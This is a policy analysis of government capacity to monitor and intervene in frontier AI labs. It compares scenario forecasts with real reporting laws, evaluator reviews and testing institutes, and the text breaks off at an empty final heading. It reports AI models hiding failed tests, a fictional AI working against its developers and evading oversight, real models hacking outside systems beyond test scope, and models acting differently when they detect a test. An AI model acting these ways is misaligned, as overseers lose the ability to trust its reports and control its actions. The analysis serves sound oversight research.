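# State capacity to observe and intervene in frontier AI development: what rival scenarios assume and what the record shows

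## The rival scenarios and what they require of governments

State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Here, state capacity concerns a small group of companies known in the field as frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several long accounts of where these labs are heading have appeared since 2025, and governments play very different roles in them. In one, officials find out late that a company's AI is working against it. In another, ordinary regulators cope much as they did with cars and aircraft. In a third, the United States and China slow the work down together.

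### Work inside the labs

A lab trains a model by using software to adjust the numbers inside a large neural network, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Internal deployment is the lab's use of a model for its own work, before releasing it to the public or without ever releasing it. Much of that work is AI research. A model that can write code and run experiments helps the lab build the next model, and this help is most valuable while competitors lack it, so the lab has a reason to delay releasing its best model.

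*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this effect with a research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes algorithmic progress in one week that would otherwise take a week and a half, including the time its experiments need to run. *AI 2027* estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster. A high multiplier does not mean the gains will last long. If human researchers would exhaust an approach in five to ten years, a lab with a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in about 18 to 37 days.

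A government's visibility is what it knows about the models, experiments and incidents inside a lab. Even perfect visibility would not settle whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals or behaviour its developers did not intend, because the developers themselves can miss it. They can write down how a model should behave and train it towards that description, but they have no dependable way to look inside the model and check whether the training worked, so they infer this from what the model does.

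### Four accounts of the future

In a fast-takeover scenario, AI automates AI research, improves within months, and escapes human control. A counter-scenario rejects this path or shows how people could avoid it. Most of the argument about governments appears in one fast-takeover scenario and three counter-scenarios.

*AI 2027* is the fast-takeover scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it as a forecast in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its research and turns against it during 2027. The story then has two endings. In the race ending, the company presses on and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the United States concentrates its computing power in one project, brings in outside researchers, and gets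 a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) that answers to a small committee of executives and officials. The writers recommended neither ending. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach general human ability, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. The paper sets out a worldview rather than a point-by-point reply to the superintelligence literature. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms, laws and habits change slowly however quickly the models improve. They expect people to stay in control through audits, monitoring and ordinary safety engineering, and they consider familiar harms such as inequality, job losses and concentrated power the most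 important. They place the risk mainly in deployment, when AI is used in hospitals, on roads and in banks, and much less in development, so rapid progress inside a lab worries them far less than it worries Kokotajlo. Internal deployment is hard to place in that division, because the lab developing the AI is also using it in consequential ways. Their analysis excludes military AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a critique of *AI 2027* in July 2025. He expects things to take longer, but he grants most of the timeline for the sake of argument and disputes its last step, the easy extermination of humanity. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can by then fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against a bioweapon. He describes a dangerous, messy contest that need not end in extinction,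 and he objects to the common assumption that building one well-behaved AI hegemon is the only path. Kokotajlo (2025) replies point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees with Buterin about the hegemon but is doubtful about defence, because the leading companies may have merged by that point and a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one may already be too far behind.

The fourth text, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI research under verification, meaning each can check the other's compliance without having to trust it, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to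 change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo recorded the same month. Kokotajlo also sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. In Axios' *First look* (2026), he defended recommending a good course of action to an audience that "is probably not going to listen".

### From learning to acting

The definition of state capacity has four steps (learn, understand, decide, act), and a failure at one can prevent those that follow. A hypothetical case shows how this happens. A lab is using an unreleased model to write most of its research code, and an engineer notices that the model has been deleting the records of tests it failed.

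The country's AI office learns of this only if the company reports it or the engineer does. To understand the report, the office needs people who can tell a software fault from concealment, and enough access to the model to rerun the tests. A minister then has to decide whether to stop the model's use, knowing that a foreign rival is close behind and that the testers are not certain. To stop it, the minister needs the legal power to give the order and a practical way to confirm that every copy has stopped running.

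If the report never arrives, the testers have nothing to test and the legal power has nothing to apply to. If it does arrive, intervention still fails when nobody can interpret it, when the minister will not act on a clear warning, or when there is no lawful order that the company has to obey. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time and the failures are independent, the order takes effect about 41% of the time, and making any one step perfect raises that only to 51%. Real failures would cluster, since an office short of experts will also ask for the wrong records, but a government still gains little by perfecting a step it already does well while another does not work at all.

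Delays add up along the same chain. If the report takes two weeks, the tests six and the minister's decision four, the government takes twelve weeks to act. In that time, a lab with a research progress multiplier of 1.5 does 18 weeks' worth of ordinary algorithmic work. With a multiplier of 10, it does 120 weeks' worth, more than two years, and the order may concern a model that the lab has already replaced. A twelve-week response would be quick in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe but far too slow in the one *AI 2027* describes.

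Each text emphasizes a different step between observing AI and intervening. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to learn about AI in use through incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and to hire people who can understand the information they receive. They would leave intervention to separate regulators in each sector and rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They do not want governments to have the power to slow or stop model development, and they consider nonproliferation policies, which limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, unenforceable and likely to concentrate power.

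Buterin places less of the burden on the labs. He prefers defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to those that pursue attackers, and he distrusts universal surveillance, partly because a powerful AI could subvert it. Somebody still has to pay for the filters and sensors and install them before they are needed. As Kokotajlo pointed out, officials who trust a deceptive AI may never notice which defensive projects it has neglected.

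Plan A requires two rival governments to carry out all four steps for about a decade. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, once in force, the plan is most likely to fail at the second step, with regulators approving an AI they wrongly believe to be safe. Labs would already be publishing nearly everything about their research, so visibility alone would not prevent this mistake.

### Unable or unwilling

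A government that leaves a lab alone may lack the means to intervene, or it may have the means and choose not to use them. The two look much the same from outside. In the invented case, a minister who has no power to halt a model is unable to intervene, while one who has the power but fears losing ground to a foreign rival is unwilling. A new statute would change nothing for the unwilling minister. Governments can remedy inability with laws, staff, money and access. Unwillingness changes, if at all, when ministers revise their beliefs about the danger, voters press them to act, or they are assured that the rival will stop too.

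In *AI 2027*, the American government has considerable power to intervene. The White House wiretaps a company's employees and plans for the seizure of other firms' data centres, and OpenBrain's leaders see the executive branch as more or less the only body that could stop them. Officials could do much more than they do, but for most of the story they are held back by late understanding and fear of China. They also face a real limit on what they can do, because nobody in the story can prove whether the AI is misaligned. A more resolute president would lack the same evidence.

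Plan A assumes that the American government is willing to act. Alexander (2026), who co-wrote the earlier forecast and contributed some of the text of this one, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise and determined by authorial decree, while every other country behaves as it realistically would. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that the main government actions in the scenario are recommendations, and that nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow if governments carried them out. Plan A may therefore show that a determined American government could slow the labs, but it gives no reason to expect such a government.

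In the project's tabletop exercises, players act as presidents, chief executives and AIs. Kokotajlo counts about 100 of these games, and their results hint at how much the premise matters. In the ordinary games, leaders often did not intervene until after a shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and by then it was usually too late. About ten games began with the US and Chinese governments already inclined towards a deal, and these went much better on average. Even so, he recalls roughly two in which a new administration lifted the restrictions after a few years and the race resumed. The games reflect what players think officials would do, which is weak evidence about real officials, but they do show willingness changing faster than institutions could.

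In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that the Trump administration had been more willing to assert its authority over AI companies than he had expected, "for better or for worse". He also thinks people in Washington are good at judging what is politically possible today but bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. A forecast that assumes governments are unwilling to intervene can go out of date after one election or accident. Their ability to intervene changes more slowly, because recruiting testers and passing laws takes time.

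Unwillingness to act can also leave a government unable to act, because a government that sees no danger will not pay for testers and will have none if it later changes its mind. But unwillingness is not always a fault. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. On that view, a government that declines to halt a lab over an unproven risk has exercised judgement. Kokotajlo would call the same restraint a failure. They disagree about how dangerous the lab's work is, and could do so even if they agreed entirely about what the government is able to do.

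The counter-scenarios and the fast-takeover scenarios may disagree about whether government oversight will be effective, with the former relying on it and the latter denying it. Or they may disagree about whether governments will want to use the powers they have, whether they will use them in time, or which capacity matters, the power to stop a lab or the ability of everyone outside it to absorb the consequences. The policy record can help separate these possibilities. Cases in which a government tried and failed to get something from a lab are evidence of inability, while cases in which it had a power but did not use it are evidence about will.

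## What governments are told about work inside AI labs

In *AI 2027*, a few American officials learn about each new model months before the public does, but the company that built it largely decides whom to brief and what to tell them. The company's doubts about its most advanced model come out only when an employee leaks them. Real governments have some sources of information that the fictional one lacks, but most of these become available when a company releases a model, and the work that worries Kokotajlo happens before that.

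### Who hears what in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain assures the government in late 2025 that its new model, Agent-1, will refuse malicious requests. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. The only people who know the model's full abilities are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who infiltrated the company years earlier.

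In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. (The real institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.) OpenBrain volunteers the briefing because it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, and because officials might find out anyway and resent not being told. The officials are most interested in how well the model can hack. When China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards, company leaders tell the White House, which adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. These personnel are there to prevent theft and have no particular reason to study whether the model deceives its trainers.

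By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but most of the government still underestimates the pace of progress. The Defense Department's contract now requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. Security meant to keep secrets from China therefore also removes the people most likely to tell the US government what the company has left out.

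Britain hears nothing at this stage. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it takes that to mean only external deployment, so the promise doesn't cover a model it uses solely for its own research. Britain and America's other close intelligence allies get limited access to some copies of Agent-3 in August, when the White House wants their goodwill.

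That same month the president asks how alignment works, and OpenBrain tells him its systems are fully obedient. In September its researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and circulate a memo. In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress and the public learn of Agent-4 from the newspaper, nine months after the first officials knew about Agent-2. The story does not show the worried researchers presenting their evidence to officials themselves until after the leak, when they go before a new Oversight Committee of company and government representatives.

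In this story, defence officials readily hear about the model's capabilities, because such news impresses them and helps the company, but they don't hear about doubts over its goals. More briefings by the same executives would hardly have changed that. The officials needed a source that OpenBrain did not control, such as an inspector with access to the model, a report required by law, or an employee who could speak without losing their job.

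### Real reporting duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the US government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production and supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal officials have since depended on what companies agree to show them.

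OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with participating companies. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the signed order allows 30 days for a review before release, down from 90 in a draft. Because this period is counted back from the release date, it has no start date for a model that the company never intends to release.

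State and European rules go further, and they treat internal deployment quite differently from one another.

| Channel | What the company provides | When | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements and the June 2026 order | Access for government testers | Before public release | No duty, though a company may offer access |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, incident reports, and summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use | Incidents within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Included |
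| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework and incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours, once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Included, on California's pattern |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents | Model report around market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Largely outside |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, comes closest to covering the situation in *AI 2027*. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50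 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The company assesses its own model and then summarizes that assessment, so the office receives information the company has filtered twice. The public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

SB 53 also counts some deception by a model as a reportable incident, even when nobody is hurt. The model must have deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Agent-4's conduct in September 2027 might well qualify. But OpenBrain's evidence is circumstantial at that point, and its executives could decide, perhaps sincerely, that they have not discovered an incident, in which case the memo would stay inside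 the company.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The New York law's main advantage is that companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. Neither deadline helps governments learn of incidents that the company has not noticed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with outside evaluators, it found a fourth case, dating from January, in a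 set that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Even if the January case meets California's definition of an incident, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until about seven months after it happened.

The European code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a risk report on each of their most powerful models, normally before they put it on the market. The act exempts research and development that precedes a market release. Some internal models are arguably still covered, because the act's preamble treats a model as marketed when a company needs it internally to provide a service to others. A model that only does research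 for its developer would probably be exempt, so OpenBrain's narrow reading of "deployment" would help it nearly as much in the EU as it did in the UK.

Employees can alert governments without waiting for these timetables, if the law protects them. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The protection against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer without those duties who notices a model deleting the records of its failed tests might not be protected. Newspapers, one of which receives the leak in *AI 2027*, are not among the recipients listed in the law. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August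 2026. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers who report dangers to federal agencies or Congress.

Britain's real institute has fared better than the fictional one. In August 2026 it published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which it gave the model a hacking challenge with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had supplied the model without the safeguards it puts on general releases. A foreign government's testers found the behaviour and made it public, and the developer investigated afterwards. This arrangement works only for the models a company hands over, and British testers had no general right to demand others.

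Washington's latest agreement with the companies adds little to what officials are entitled to know. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding". The article describes it as industry self-regulation. Also on 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of these warnings through the press, much as it learns of the Agent-4 memo in the story.

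### What a private evaluator saw

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of the labs' internal work than any of these rules require them to show. In early 2026 it ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. Four competitors did this within months and without a statute, so showing outsiders an unreleased model is evidently practical.

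METR's later review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much difference private information can make. The report, published in August, covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July, including one identified only as Model 2, which was for internal use and slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. It gave METR the internal version of the report, and METR published its assessment in October.

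*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. The three reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public report would therefore have come away with too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

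Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the report alone and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the withheld examples contained. The outcome reflects well on Anthropic in this instance, but a government that relied on such reviews would need the reviewed company's permission every time.

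In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after getting much deeper access, including to extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated AI research. That was probably the most useful thing an official worried about an intelligence explosion could have heard that summer, but it became public 16 weeks after the date it applied to.

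Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks better auditing would not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she points out that companies do not make standardized claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She wants the underlying evidence made public first. On this view, even an honest confidential briefing gives officials a judgement that few independent scientists have had a chance to criticize.

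### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published evidence about pretraining loss, which labs usually keep private. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well it does so. Developers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each piece of a word that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a lower score generally means a stronger base for later training.

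OpenAI released loss scores for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these scores for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its best model assigned to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The nine months or so after the break brought as much improvement as five years at the earlier rate.

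Cotra and Denain plotted the models by release date, but OpenAI was already running the stronger ones internally before those dates. An official who wanted warning of the acceleration would have needed the figures by the start of 2026, but the public didn't get them until late November.

Officials may have known sooner, since OpenAI could have told them in a confidential briefing that left no public trace. But the California and European rules require risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and incident reports, and a company could comply with them without handing over a record of its loss. New York's act was not yet in force. It was up to OpenAI whether to tell a government, just as OpenBrain decides what to tell the National Security Council.

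*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum commenter gw, argues that an attentive agency could largely have worked this out from public information. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and observers widely believed that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. On this reading, the steep stretch is OpenAI catching up after a long stall, and ordinary human research may explain most of it, which would make the break less alarming. An agency would still have to guess at the size of the break, because executives' remarks contain no measurements.

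Published test results would not have filled the gap. The February change of pace does not appear in two broad indices of AI capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item about a METR research note of 5 December. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs.

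An agency that tracked only pretraining loss would have made the opposite mistake a few years earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's chart, although they are nearly three years apart. Almost all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

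The disclosure prompted another on 4 December, when Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) and remarked that labs rarely share such data. The reason, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained in his post (quoted by Mowshowitz), is that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of where a company stands. Pachocki accepted that disadvantage because he wants the labs to agree on common limits. A duty to report loss confidentially to a government would spare companies most of the disadvantage and give officials the figures even when a company chose not to publish them.

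### What both camps want disclosed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk in November 2025, a year before these disclosures. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed the joint essay for the fast-takeover scenario, *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor signed for *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, had brought them together and wrote the first draft. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

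The five agree that developers should have to be open about their safety measures, that whistleblowers need stronger protection, and that governments must build the expertise to follow the industry. They want independent auditors to examine systems both during training and at the end of it. Narayanan and Kapoor signed on to this even though they place most of the risk in deployment. Audits during training would also close the loophole that keeps London uninformed in *AI 2027*.

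They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything remotely like one, would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. To prevent such secrecy, they want companies to quickly give the public information about trends in capabilities, the rules they try to instil in their models, alignment and control methods, safety incidents and relevant test results. By that standard, the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* is secret even though the government receives regular briefings, because the briefings reach only a few dozen officials and not the public. Existing laws cover some of this information, mainly safety measures and incidents. OpenAI chose to publish its loss record, which falls under capability trends.

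Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for governments to be able to see inside AI labs, and do not assume they already can. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, whose scenario describes a fast takeover, are asking for the same thing. The two groups disagree about what a government should conclude from the information. Kokotajlo's group expects progress to accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even fully automated research would run into bottlenecks outside the lab, such as a shortage of real-world data, and they doubt that anyone can build an AI as generally able as top humans without long feedback from real use.

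The two sides also differ in how much they trust safeguards, though Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can help manage a system whose alignment has failed. The other three accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail against much stronger ones. A report that a lab's monitoring had caught its model cheating might therefore reassure Narayanan and Kapoor, because the monitoring worked, but alarm the other three, because the next model may be better at hiding its cheating.

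Kokotajlo could also see falling loss on OpenAI's code as an early sign of the feedback loop he fears, while Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that predicting the code better is still a long way from running a hospital or a bank. In a passage that Asterisk reproduces, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself recursively. The first evidence of such self-improvement would probably appear in a lab's internal records, which no government yet has a general right to see.

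## Whether government evaluators have the staff, skills and model access they need

A government that obtained a lab's internal records would still need people who could interpret them, and it would learn more by testing the model itself. The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Union has the AI Office, a regulator that can also test models. AISI has much more money for testing than CAISI, but of the three, only the AI Office has a legal right to demand access to a model.

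### What an evaluation involves

What evaluators can learn about a model depends on which version they can test. Labs seldom hand over the weights, so testers usually send requests to a copy running on the company's machines. Through the public interface, they meet the same safeguards as any customer, meaning the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A refusal there is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since it may be able to do what it refused to do. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a criminal could get from the model by stealing it or by finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. If a company uses a model only for its own research, testers need access to that model, and preferably to its chains of thought and the logs of its work.

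For the hacking tests that AISI reported in August, Anthropic gave it a version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. Even when evaluators have that much access, the model they are testing can change. After AISI published its results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of it.

The testers then choose tasks that approximate the danger. For hacking, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview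 was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI has been measuring hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests as models pass the old ones. Building these tests takes experienced hackers, and building tests for weapons risks takes chemists and biologists. Outside organizations can do some of this work for governments. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry-risk tests made through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But tests that draw on weapons designs or an intelligence agency's own hacking methods need staff with security clearances and computers approved for classified information.

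A model can also fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. Drawing out its full ability, which specialists call elicitation, takes skill and can be costly. AISI warned in a July 2026 briefing that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. Suppose each attempt at the network attack has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others. A tester who pays for one attempt will see a failure 70% of the time and may conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack, but an attacker who pays for ten will succeed at least once 97% of the time.

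Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow the range but require more resources. Tests for misalignment are harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in actual use, and only people who know how models are trained are likely to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain more broadly that tests measure what is easy to measure. One example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. The complaint applies less to AISI's simulation, because a 32-step break-in resembles real hacking much more closely than a bar exam resembles legal practice. It applies fully to any attempt to predict before release how a model will affect hospitals or banks.

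Evaluators' results must also reach someone who can act on them. AISI has a short route because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI has a weaker connection to decision-makers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 days before the US government forced the model offline in June 2026, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. A warning from Amazon reportedly prompted it instead. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) identifies Amazon's point of contact as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

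### What each body has to work with

| Body | Money and staff | Access to models | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year from Congress and a $10 million loan spread over two years; less than a third of AISI's staff | By agreement with companies | None |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | By agreement, often before release | None |
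| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers, economists and policy officials | Can demand access under the AI Act | Can impose fines and require changes |
| NSA and CISA (US) | NSA's budget is secret; CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025 | By agreement, for up to 30 days before release to selected partners | None under the June 2026 order |

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and operators of services such as water and power defend against hackers.

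AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding by Transformer's count and about eight times by that of ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The counts probably differ because of a loan that raises CAISI's funding this year from about $10 million to $15 million. By either count, Britain spends several times as much as the United States on testing models that are mostly American. Congress could match AISI's budget for well under $100 million a year, a trivial sum for the federal government, so a lack of money cannot explain why CAISI is so small. The government's unwillingness to spend more has reduced its ability to test models.

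Pay is a harder problem. AISI's August 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. The highest consists of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 "technical allowance", so AISI nearly doubles basic pay to attract its most senior specialists. Leading labs can still pay far more. The successful applicant must also pass a security check and should normally have lived in Britain for five years, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models in San Francisco.

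AISI also offers recruits early access to models, freedom to publish and plenty of computing power. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

CAISI is short of money and stable leadership, but Transformer reports that its staff is widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of CAISI's parent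 body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run CAISI on an acting basis since then.

Before all this, the American institute did publish tests of American models. In November 2024, under its old name, it and AISI released a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before Anthropic put it on sale. In one set of tasks, a modest test of whether AI could do AI research, the model had to make a small machine-learning system better or faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% matched the best that people had managed. The model averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model tested.

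More recently, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that Britain's AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work. That may be right, but companies decide what goes into these documents and may have left out findings that CAISI reported.

CAISI has also had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the web page describing the agreements and gave no explanation. Such agreements depend on goodwill from both sides, and a company can decline to supply a model to either the US or the UK government.

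In the European Union, the AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, to test the models through their interfaces or by examining source code, and to seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office has to enforce a long statute as well as run tests, and most of its staff are not model testers. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with technical assessments, including assessments of loss of control. The AI Act requires the office to protect the trade secrets it obtains, so the public may learn little of what it finds. The office also has little authority over models that a company uses only for research.

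### How Washington reassigned testing in 2026

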